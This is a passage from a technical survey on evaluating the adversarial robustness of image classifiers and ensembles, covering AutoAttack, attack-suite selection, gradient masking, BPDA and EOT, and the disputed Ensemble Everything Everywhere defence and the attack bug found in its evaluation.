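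Gowal and colleagues use an example of this kind to motivate their MultiTargeted attack, which aims each restart at a different wrong class t and maximises z_t − z_y. They prove that it finds the best perturbation for any linear classifier if there are at least as many restarts as wrong classes. In a million trials on random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.2% of the inputs that had an adversarial example. It succeeded on 92.4% when only one wrong class was within reach, which is more likely with a good classifier. The guarantee does not cover deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases where ordinary PGD does better.

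In tests on trained networks, targeted attacks have mostly done better than untargeted ones. Croce and Hein compared five untargeted restarts with runs aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Targeting lowered the measured accuracy of 35 of 36 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 points. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

Fixing a target also helps when attacking an ensemble. A common target pushes all the members towards the same mistake, so their errors do not cancel out.

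### Norms and budgets

Scionis and colleagues show that a defence's result in one norm poorly predicts its result in another. Of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences, the one that ranked first in L∞ ranked thirteenth in L0, fourteenth in L1 and sixteenth in L2. Even a model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations together ranked third in L1 but fifteenth in L∞. An ensemble's gain from diversity can also depend on the norm, as it did for two linear members that respond to different pixels.

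Testing at several budgets also checks the attack. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, an attack should succeed on every picture, and Cinà and colleagues treat a lower success rate as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly.

### Source models

An evaluator can also generate perturbations using models other than the target. If the target's own gradients mislead the attack, those of a similar model may not. *MUTEN* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) creates similar models without training by altering 1 to 4% of the target's weights or neurons, which can mean adding noise to weights, shuffling them or disconnecting neurons. It generates many such mutants, keeps a set whose internal representations differ, and averages the gradients of those mutants and the original model.

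On an undefended CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255, one mutant raised PGD's success rate by 32 percentage points and ten raised it by 43. Diverse mutants worked better than randomly chosen ones. The shortened Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate fell by 9 points with one mutant but rose by 21 with ten. At very small budgets, averaging sometimes weakened attacks. PGD ran for only 20 steps, and a longer attack or a different loss might have achieved some of the same gain. The computation required rises in proportion to the number of models.

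Input transformations have a similar purpose. The attacker computes gradients on resized or shifted copies of the image, so the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions.

Source models can help attacks that do not use the target's gradients. The Boundary Attack uses only the classifier's output label and normally tries random directions. When Tashiro and colleagues chose its directions using the gradients of other trained networks, the median perturbation on ImageNet was a third of the size that two leading label-only attacks needed. Networks with random weights did not provide useful directions. This approach could suit attacks on a majority vote, which returns only a label, because a white-box attacker can use the ensemble's members as source models.

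### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines several of these variations in one fixed attack suite. Croce and Hein designed it so that evaluators would not have to tune anything for each new defence. It consists of four parts:

| Part | How it searches | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Follows gradients within a fixed budget | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | The same, towards a chosen wrong class | 9 targets, 100 steps each |
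| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation, using a linear approximation of the boundary between two classes | 9 targets, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and looks only at the scores | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD (APGD) replaces PGD's fixed step size with a rule. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region, and adds some momentum by carrying over a quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, it reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of these checkpoints, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

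- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss, or the first condition halves the step size. After each halving, the attack returns to the best point found so far. An attack that halves its step size at each of the first six checkpoints takes steps of ε/32 by step 88, so it explores the region early and refines the best result later.

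Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were defences that masked their gradients, and PGD did best against these with very large steps throughout.

They then ran the complete suite on 49 models from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. The table shows five of the 49. Two are networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, each on a different data set, and three are CIFAR-10 defences by Wang and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues. The Pang defence in the table is a later one than ADP.

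| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
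| Pang and colleagues | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

FAB found no adversarial examples against Xiao and colleagues' defence, where Square Attack's random search did best. On Pang and colleagues' defence, cross-entropy was almost useless, while the other gradient attacks succeeded on every picture. Targeted DLR was the most reliable attack, never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four on any model, but adding the other attacks still improved on its results.

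For randomised defences, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step, so that the attack follows the expected direction instead of one random draw. They also leave out FAB because it stops very close to the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct answer. Their tests included Wang and colleagues' ensemble of five noisy networks, which had a reported accuracy of 51.5%. Its accuracy was 48.8% under APGD with cross-entropy, 49.4% under APGD with DLR and 45.6% under the whole suite, so the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

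Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest one. For example, it badly overestimated the robustness of the *Ensemble everything everywhere* defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's best-known accuracy alongside its AutoAttack result. The paper replaces AutoAttack's four fixed attacks with an automatic search for a good suite.

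Square Attack is particularly weak against hard votes because it relies on small changes in the scores, and a vote among three members gives only a few possible counts. It can make progress if the evaluator gives it the members' average scores instead, but it is then optimizing a different objective from the vote.

### Scoring each input by its worst result

AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of its parts succeeds. For a set of attacks, with δ_a(x) the perturbation that attack a makes for picture x, the worst-case robust accuracy is

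$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \min_{a}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x+\delta_a(x)) = y\,\big].$$

Suppose a model labels ten clean images correctly, and three attacks use the same norm and budget:

| Attack | Images it breaks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 7 | 90% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 7 | 30% |

The average of the three separate accuracies is 70%, which is misleading because it is the accuracy against an attacker who picks one attack at random and never tries another. Accuracy under the strongest attack alone is 60%, still twice the worst-case accuracy of 30%. Leaving out attack C, which looks weak, would raise the worst-case accuracy to 40% because no other attack breaks image 7.

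The accuracies under the separate attacks do not determine the worst-case accuracy under all of them. If B and C broke only images that A also breaks, the worst-case accuracy would be 60%, and if no two attacks broke the same image, it would be 10%. The evaluator therefore needs each attack's result on each image. With minimum-norm attacks, the evaluator keeps the smallest distance at which any attack succeeded on each image.

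An evaluator might find one perturbation that fools member 1 of an ensemble and another that fools member 2, and wrongly conclude that the attack defeats both. The attacker submits only one altered image, so a single perturbation must change the ensemble's combined answer.

The other mistake is to count a randomised ensemble as broken if any one of many attacks produces an error, which understates its robustness. If the ensemble misclassifies a picture 10% of the time by chance, 20 ineffective attacks will still produce at least one error 88% of the time. Croce and Hein avoid this mistake by choosing, for each picture, the attack that does best on average over five runs. Testing the chosen perturbation again with fresh random draws would remove any remaining effect of luck in the selection.

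### AttackBench and robustness curves

A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every budget, and a good attack produces a curve that falls early. Cinà and colleagues use these curves to score the attacks in AttackBench. They combine all the attacks into an ideal one that takes the smallest distance found for each picture. An attack's score depends on the area under its curve, A, compared with the area under the ideal curve, A*:

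$$\text{score} = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}} .$$

Here ρ₀ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the ideal curve reaches zero. If the smallest known distances for three correctly classified pictures are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then ε₀ is 0.6 and A* is 0.4. If an attack finds distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the area under its curve up to ε₀ is about 0.433 and it scores 83%.

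On CIFAR-10, the best attacks scored 98.4 in L0, 93.2 in L1, 92.9 in L2 and 97.6 in L∞. None reached 100 on either data set, so combining attacks found smaller perturbations than any single attack did. An attack with a low score can still be useful in a suite. Foolbox's version of the Brendel-Bethge attack succeeded on only 38% of images in the L2 tests, even without a distance limit. But Tramèr and colleagues used that kind of attack to find the last adversarial examples for ADP after PGD had stopped improving.

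### The attack frontier

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended this work from scoring single attacks to building suites of attacks. They call the combined curve of a pool of attacks the attack frontier. Running every attack in full takes a lot of computation, so they look for a smaller suite whose curve comes close to the frontier. They measure computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model.

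Their greedy method starts with no queries assigned. It then compares every way of giving more queries to one attack run and picks the one with the largest gain per query:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{suite's new score} - \text{suite's old score}}{\text{queries added}} .$$

If 100 more queries for one attack would raise the score by 0.5 points and 400 for another would raise it by 1.2, the method chooses the first. It continues until the queries run out or nothing improves the score. For L2 with 4,000 queries, it assigned 1,000 to the ALMA attack, 1,400 to PDGD and 1,600 to minimum-norm versions of APGD with two losses. Nearly half of these queries went to random restarts. With 8,000 queries, it added attacks aimed at particular classes.

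Scionis and colleagues built the suites using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others. The table shows the number of those 13 defences against which the new suite was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Customary budget, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The advantage is clearest in L2, where the new suite lowered accuracy at the usual budget by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack. In L∞, AutoAttack lowered accuracy at that budget by an average of 0.2 points more than the new suite. The whole-curve comparison suits minimum-norm attacks better than AutoAttack, because AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and drew straight lines between the results.

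The choice of budget also affects the ranking of defences, as the CIFAR-10 results in L2 showed. In L∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places as ε varied. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the area under their curves. This avoids choosing a budget, but it can hide a model's weakness at the budget that matters for a particular use.

They also suggest a way to save computation. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new defence, because more queries can only lower its curve. However, the older defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it below the new defence's, so the rejection is valid only for that attack suite.

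The frontier depends on the pool in the same way. Suppose the pool in the ten-image example contained only attacks A and B. The combined accuracy would be 40%, and a suite that matched it would score 100%, even though attack C breaks another image. A perfect score therefore means that the suite found everything the pool could find, but a stronger attack may still exist. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks and may not faithfully test defences with misleading gradients or steps that have no gradient. A majority vote is one such step.

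### A protocol for an ensemble

The following test of an image ensemble uses these results and the attacks designed for particular aggregation rules. Its settings are starting points, and a difficult defence may need more.

| Stage | Attack | Objective | Steps and restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD | Cross-entropy of the combined output, then targeted DLR for the nine highest-scoring wrong classes | 100 steps, five output-diversified starts for each objective |
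| 2 | APGD, or ARC if the system picks members at random | A loss that fits the aggregation rule, such as the weakest remaining member for a vote | 100 steps, five starts |
| 3 | MORA | The members' outputs, with weights that change during the search | 100 steps, five starts |
| 4 | DDN for L2 or FMN for L∞, and Carlini-Wagner as a check in L2 | Margin of the combined output | 1,000 steps; for Carlini-Wagner, nine values of c with 1,000 steps each |
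| 5 | Square Attack, or a label-only attack for a hard vote | Combined scores or final label | 5,000 queries |
| 6 | Transfer | High-confidence examples from an undefended ensemble and from a second ensemble trained like the target | As in stage 1 |

For an ensemble that averages probabilities, the logarithms of the averages can serve as logits in stages 1 and 4. For a hard vote, the attack steps can be computed from averaged logits, but success depends only on the vote. The system under attack must include any detectors, and a perturbation that triggers a rejection does not count as a success.

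The evaluator should use the same pictures throughout, ideally at least 1,000. At an accuracy of 50%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 points. Later stages can skip pictures on which an earlier attack has already succeeded, which saves a lot of time on weak defences. But if every attack also runs on a smaller common sample, such as 200 pictures, the evaluator can measure how often different attacks succeed on the same pictures.

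To check whether the search has finished, the evaluator repeats stage 1 with 1,000 steps on the surviving pictures. If accuracy falls by more than about one point, 100 steps were too few. Accuracy should also reach zero when the budget is very large. If the transferred examples in stage 6 fool the defence on many pictures that survived the white-box attacks, the gradients are probably misleading and the evaluator needs to design an attack specifically for that defence.

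The published results should include:

- clean accuracy, the accuracy under each attack and the worst-case accuracy for each norm;
- a robustness curve that includes the customary budget;
- the exact aggregation rule, objectives, step counts, restarts and software versions;
- each member's accuracy on the final adversarial examples;
- the same tests on a single adversarially trained network with about as many weights as the whole ensemble;
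- the number of pictures that each stage broke after all the earlier ones had failed.

If the last stage still breaks many pictures, another kind of attack would probably break more.

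## Gradient masking and the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence

Running many attacks helps little if gradient masking makes them all miss the same adversarial examples. Defensive distillation and single-step adversarial training can mask the gradients of a single network. Many ensembles can also mask gradients by combining their members with votes, medians or random choices.

The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence of 2024 combined predictions with a median-like rule and used a lot of randomness. Its measured robustness rivalled that of the best adversarially trained models until two groups attacked it with methods designed to account for gradient masking.

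### How gradients become useless

| Cause | Example | What happens to the gradient | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated outputs | Defensive distillation | It rounds to zero | A loss on logits |
| A part with no useful derivative | Rounding, majority voting | It is zero or undefined | BPDA |
| Randomness | Added noise, a random choice of member | It changes from one run to the next | EOT |
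| Very long computations | A loop that cleans the picture before classification | It vanishes or explodes | A change of variables |
| A spiky loss | k-winners-take-all | It leads to a minor local maximum | A smoother substitute, or a search without gradients |

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. None of the nine had a proof of its claimed white-box robustness, and seven relied on a kind of gradient masking that the paper calls "obfuscated gradients", because the masking follows from the way the defence works. The paper's attacks reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, which the paper counts as a partial break. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training.

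Square Attack did best against Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence, which has a deliberately spiky loss. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the defence keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the predictions change abruptly.

An evaluator cannot rule out masking by checking the code for non-differentiable parts. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a remarkable degree of masking in fully differentiable models. Masking also varies in extent, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises existing tests for mostly giving yes-or-no answers.

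### BPDA

A network computes its output in a forward pass, from the image to the logits, and its gradient in a backward pass, from the loss to the pixels. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which leaves the forward pass unchanged but, in the backward pass, replaces the part that obstructs the gradient with a differentiable approximation.

In the simplest case, a defence applies some function g to the picture before the classifier f sees it. If g is meant to remove noise, it changes most pictures very little, so g(x) ≈ x and its derivative is roughly 1. The attacker therefore uses

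$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\,\Big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\,\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

Suppose g rounds a pixel value v to one decimal place, and the classifier's margin is 1.9 − 3g(v). Rounding gives a flat staircase, so the true slope is zero almost everywhere. BPDA uses the slope of −3 that the classifier would have without rounding, and raises the value by 0.02 per step:

| Pixel value | After rounding | Margin | True slope | Slope under BPDA |
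|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.66 | 0.7 | −0.2 | | |

Nothing seems to happen for three steps, and then the classifier makes an error. An attacker who removed the rounding from both passes might stop too early. At 0.64 the margin without rounding is −0.02, which looks like a success, but the real system rounds the value back to 0.6 and classifies the picture correctly. Athalye and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice, where replacing a defence's non-differentiable part on both passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

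BPDA also works on a part in the middle or at the end of a network, as long as the attacker can find a differentiable function that behaves similarly. For a majority vote, that function could be a softmax with a low temperature, like the one in MORA. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

Some defences run an optimisation loop that replaces the image with a similar one from a restricted set. An attacker can differentiate through the whole loop, but the gradient tends to vanish or explode because the computation is long. Athalye and colleagues instead write the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker then searches over z and can skip the loop when computing gradients.

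### EOT

A randomised defence gives a different gradient each time it runs. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws r₁ to r_n:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y).$$

Suppose the average gradient for one pixel value is 0.1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. One draw then has the correct sign only 54% of the time, so a sign step is hardly better than a random one. Averaging 25 draws raises this to 69%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%, but an attack that uses 100 draws per step has to compute 100 times as many gradients.

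Whether choosing a member at random hinders PGD depends on how similar the members are. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* found that PGD without EOT was extremely effective against a randomised ensemble whose members shared an architecture and had only standard training. The perturbations PGD found worked on all the members. A randomised ensemble of diverse models appeared robust to PGD without EOT, but AutoAttack remained effective against it.

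EOT improves the gradient estimate but does not correct a badly chosen objective, such as the expected loss that weakened PGD in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if a white-box attack is working properly:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack has more chances to find the same errors |
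| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker has all of the black-box attacker's information and more |
| An attack with an unlimited budget leaves accuracy above zero | The attacker could replace the picture with one of another class |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | A directed search should do better than 100,000 random guesses |
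| A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful | Every perturbation within the smaller budget is still allowed |

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine learning for paper ballots, reports that iterative attacks with cross-entropy failed to reduce the accuracy of its ResNet-20 networks to zero, even at a budget of 255/255, which lets every pixel take any value. Against one version of the network, the momentum method left an accuracy of 16%. On another version, FGSM reduced accuracy to zero but the iterative attacks did not, so that version showed two warning signs of gradient masking.

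Several defences already described also showed signs of gradient masking. The eight-member ADP ensemble, for instance, was more accurate under a white-box attack than under transferred examples. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list of signs may not cover every case of masking, so a test that shows none of them can still be wrong.

### Planted adversarial examples

The warning signs appear only if something has gone badly wrong. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a more active check, which changes the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists and then runs the attack to see whether it finds one. For each test picture, the procedure is:

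1. Draw random altered pictures from well inside the budget, and one or more at exactly the maximum distance ε.
2. Run them all through the network up to its last layer, and record that layer's inputs.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, which assigns the original and the inner pictures to one class and the outer pictures to the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
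4. Run the original attack on the new classifier.

Every outer picture is now an adversarial example within the budget. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try about as many random perturbations as the attack makes queries. If these succeed almost as often as the attack, the test was too easy to be informative. Adding inner pictures makes the test harder, and adding outer pictures makes it easier.

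An attack on a defence with a detector must avoid detection as well as fool the classifier, so the detector must accept the outer pictures used in the test. A second version of the test reverses the detector's decision, so an attack cannot pass by ignoring the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced one defence's ensemble of output layers with a newly trained ensemble of two-class layers.

The test flagged the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences. Researchers had already broken nine of these 11. One of the two remaining flagged defences had a reported accuracy of 60.15%, but its evaluation scored only 0.04 on the test. The evaluation code had allowed some of the network's internal statistics to change during the attack. Holding these statistics constant and increasing PGD from 20 to 75 steps raised the score to 1.0 and cut the defence's accuracy to 1% or less. The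 other flagged defence was a detector with a reported robustness of 99%, which fell below 12% under an attack designed to evade it.

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack steered the model away from its original prediction instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted test could not reveal this flaw because its new classifier labels every original picture correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. A failed test shows only that the attack is too weak to judge the defence.

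### How Ensemble Everything Everywhere works

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, is a single network that acts as an ensemble. It has three main parts.

Before classification, the defence makes versions of a CIFAR image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then scales all four back to full size and stacks them into one input with twelve colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

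Each member of the ensemble is a linear classifier that predicts the class from the output of a different layer of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, most earlier layers still predict dog. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly affected layers in the same group. As with DVERGE, this low transfer does not show that the members withstand an attack on all of them together.

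The aggregation rule, CrossMax, is meant to stop one badly fooled member from dominating the result, as it can when an ensemble averages logits. With z_ik as member i's logit for class k, it computes

$$z'_{ik} = z_{ik} - \max_j z_{ij}, \qquad z''_{ik} = z'_{ik} - \max_m z'_{mk}, \qquad \text{score}_k = \operatorname{median}_i\, z''_{ik} .$$

The first step subtracts each member's highest logit from all of that member's logits. The second step subtracts, from each class's values, the highest value any member now gives that class. The rule then picks the class with the highest median across members. When the members are layers of one network, it uses the third-highest value instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate. The idea comes from Vickrey auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

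In this invented example with three members, the picture shows a cat and an attack has made member 3 very confident that it is a fox:

| | Logits for cat, dog, fox | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, 0, −3 |
| Member 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −1, −3 |
| Member 3 | 0, 1, 12 | −12, −11, 0 | −12, −10, 0 |
| Average | 2.3, 1.7, **4.3** | | |
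| Median | | | **0**, −1, −3 |

Averaging the logits gives fox, while CrossMax gives cat. CrossMax can also produce a misleading gradient. Suppose the attacker wants the answer "dog" and raises member 1's dog logit from 2 to 2.5. Member 1 has the highest value for dog after the first step, so the second step now subtracts a less negative number from every member's dog value, and the dog score falls from −1 to −1.5. An attacker following the gradient would therefore lower member 1's dog logit, even though raising the dog logits of members 1 and 2 to 5 and 7 would make dog the winner. If the ensemble averaged its logits, raising any member's dog logit would always raise the dog score.

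### The claimed robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. An ensemble of three of these networks kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training. A small amount of single-step adversarial training raised these figures to 78.1% and 51.3%. The best models on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time had 73.7% and 42.7%.

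The CIFAR-10 results came from only 128 images, so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The choice of measure also affects the figures. On CIFAR-100, the overall accuracy was 48.2%, but the accuracy in the column for the second of AutoAttack's two attacks was only 37.3%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the overall figure as the accuracy measured when the altered images go through the network again, so fresh noise may have undone some successful attacks.

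They also used CrossMax to combine ten separately trained CIFAR-10 networks. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in the published order, 4% with neither, and at most 4% with only one or with both in reverse order. They concluded from these and further tests that CrossMax improves robustness and very likely does not mask gradients. But the rise from 4% to 22% could also come from gradient masking, which would raise the measured accuracy of the same ten networks.

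Another argument for the defence was the appearance of its perturbations. When an attack starts from a plain grey picture and raises the score of some class, it produces something like noise on an ordinary network, but on this defence it produced recognisable apples and other objects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggested that a model whose perturbations make sense to people will also be robust. The recognisable results also seemed to show that the gradients worked.

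### The attack by Zhang and colleagues

*Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) combines the work of two groups that had attacked the defence independently. The corrected version, from February 2025, begins with two diagnostic tests.

They first plotted the loss around a picture, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other in a random direction. The surface was full of spikes. Holding the random changes fixed made it much smoother, though it still had a significant local minimum. Averaging over many random draws made the overall shape clear but left small spikes. They then ran the planted-example test with the original evaluation code, which found the planted example only 60% of the time. That is below Zimmermann and colleagues' threshold of 95%, which alone was reason to distrust the published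 accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 images from each data set at the same budget of 8/255. Because the defence uses randomness, they ran every test ten times and averaged the results.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| … made on a copy that averages logits | 32.6% | 22.2% |
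| … with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| … with more steps and draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| APGD on the averaging copy, with EOT | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| … with a larger budget at the start | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| … with 1,000 steps | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| PGD and APGD combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The third row shows that running PGD for longer did better than AutoAttack, probably because many steps average out some of the randomness. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from making perturbations on a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then testing them on the real defence. These transferred perturbations worked better than ones made on the defence directly, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking and strong evidence against the claim that CrossMax did not mask gradients.

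The next largest drop came from ordinary tuning. The final PGD attack used up to 400 additional steps and up to 100 random draws per step, where AutoAttack uses 20. It also replaced cross-entropy with the logit-margin loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Using more than 100 draws did not consistently help. The APGD attack started with three times the allowed budget, then dropped to twice the budget and finally to the budget itself, so that it could find a promising direction before it had to stay close to the original image.

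The final accuracies are upper bounds, and testing on only 100 pictures gives a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, but 10.9% on CIFAR-10 is still far below the 44.0% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues did not test the three-network or adversarially trained versions of the defence, because neither the models nor their training code were public. The headline claims of 72% and 78% therefore have not been directly refuted, but they came from the same kind of test that overstated the smaller model's accuracy by about 50 points.

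The result also undermines the argument that recognisable perturbations are evidence of robustness. An attack that follows the gradient can produce a convincing apple when it may change the image without limit, yet fail to find a change within 8/255 that fools the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients and low robustness.

### A bug in the attack

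In the first version of this evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reported even lower final accuracies of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. Their early steps matched those in the table, but the last two differed. In those steps, they took the perturbations from the averaging copy, continued PGD on the real defence with CrossMax, and restarted this stage several times. This appeared to lower CIFAR-10 accuracy from 27.5% to 19.8% and then to 3.5%.

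Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which recorded the size of every perturbation, and got inconsistent results. In December 2024 he examined the original program and found that each stage measured the budget from the output of the stage before it:

```
faulty version                          correct version

x' ← x                                  x' ← x
repeat for each stage:                  repeat for each stage:
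    x' ← PGD starting at x',                x' ← PGD starting at x',
         within 8/255 of x'                      within 8/255 of x
```

Each call to PGD stayed within its limit, but the changes added up. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that the largest change was 8/255 after the first stage, 15.8/255 after the second and 23.6/255 after the third. The change in one picture was 83/255, more than ten times the limit and easy to see. With the default setting of 20 stages, the total could in principle reach 160/255.

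Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged the mistake within days and thanked Fort in the corrected report for finding it. As a simple safeguard, they recommended saving the final pictures to disk and having a separate program check them against the original pictures and the unmodified defence.

Unlike most errors in an attack, this one made the defence look weaker than it was, and the success rate of nearly 100% did not reveal it. Checking the maximum difference between each altered picture and its original would have exposed the error immediately.

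Fort also argued that the defence is still meaningfully robust. He attacked a stronger version, which used all 54 layers of the network, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with the correct budget. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' 13.6% because the models differed, but it is less than half the accuracy originally claimed. Fort gives few details of the attack.

He also disputes what should count as an error. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered pictures that had fooled the defence, along with a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the model, seeing a road where the original showed a house and a mountain where the original showed the sea. If a perturbation changes what people see, the model's new answer is arguably correct.

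The objection is reasonable in principle, because the usual definition assumes that small perturbations never change the true class. But two pictures and a restricted choice of answers cannot show how often they do. Zhang and colleagues found interpretable changes in some of their own adversarial examples, such as a cat that became more like a dog, but not in others. A fair test would show people a random sample of the successful attacks and ask them to name each object in their own words.

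### Can a program design the attack?

AutoAttack's fixed settings overestimated this defence's accuracy by 51 points on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues had argued in 2020 that such failures are unavoidable. After breaking thirteen defences, they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked against all of them and each attack needed careful tuning.

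But they also observed that they had needed no new techniques, and Zhang and colleagues said the same about Ensemble Everything Everywhere. If breaking a defence mainly means choosing and adjusting known methods, a program might learn to do it. The disagreement is partly about which part of the work counts as automated. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a history of image attacks in which a person typically wrote some code for the particular defence, and the algorithm then found adversarial examples far more effectively than any person could.

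Automatic searches for attack suites, such as Scionis and colleagues' greedy method, choose the attacks, step counts and restarts. They would probably have found that longer runs helped against Ensemble Everything Everywhere. But they choose from a fixed pool of attacks and do not alter the defence, so they would not have replaced CrossMax with an average unless someone had added that option.

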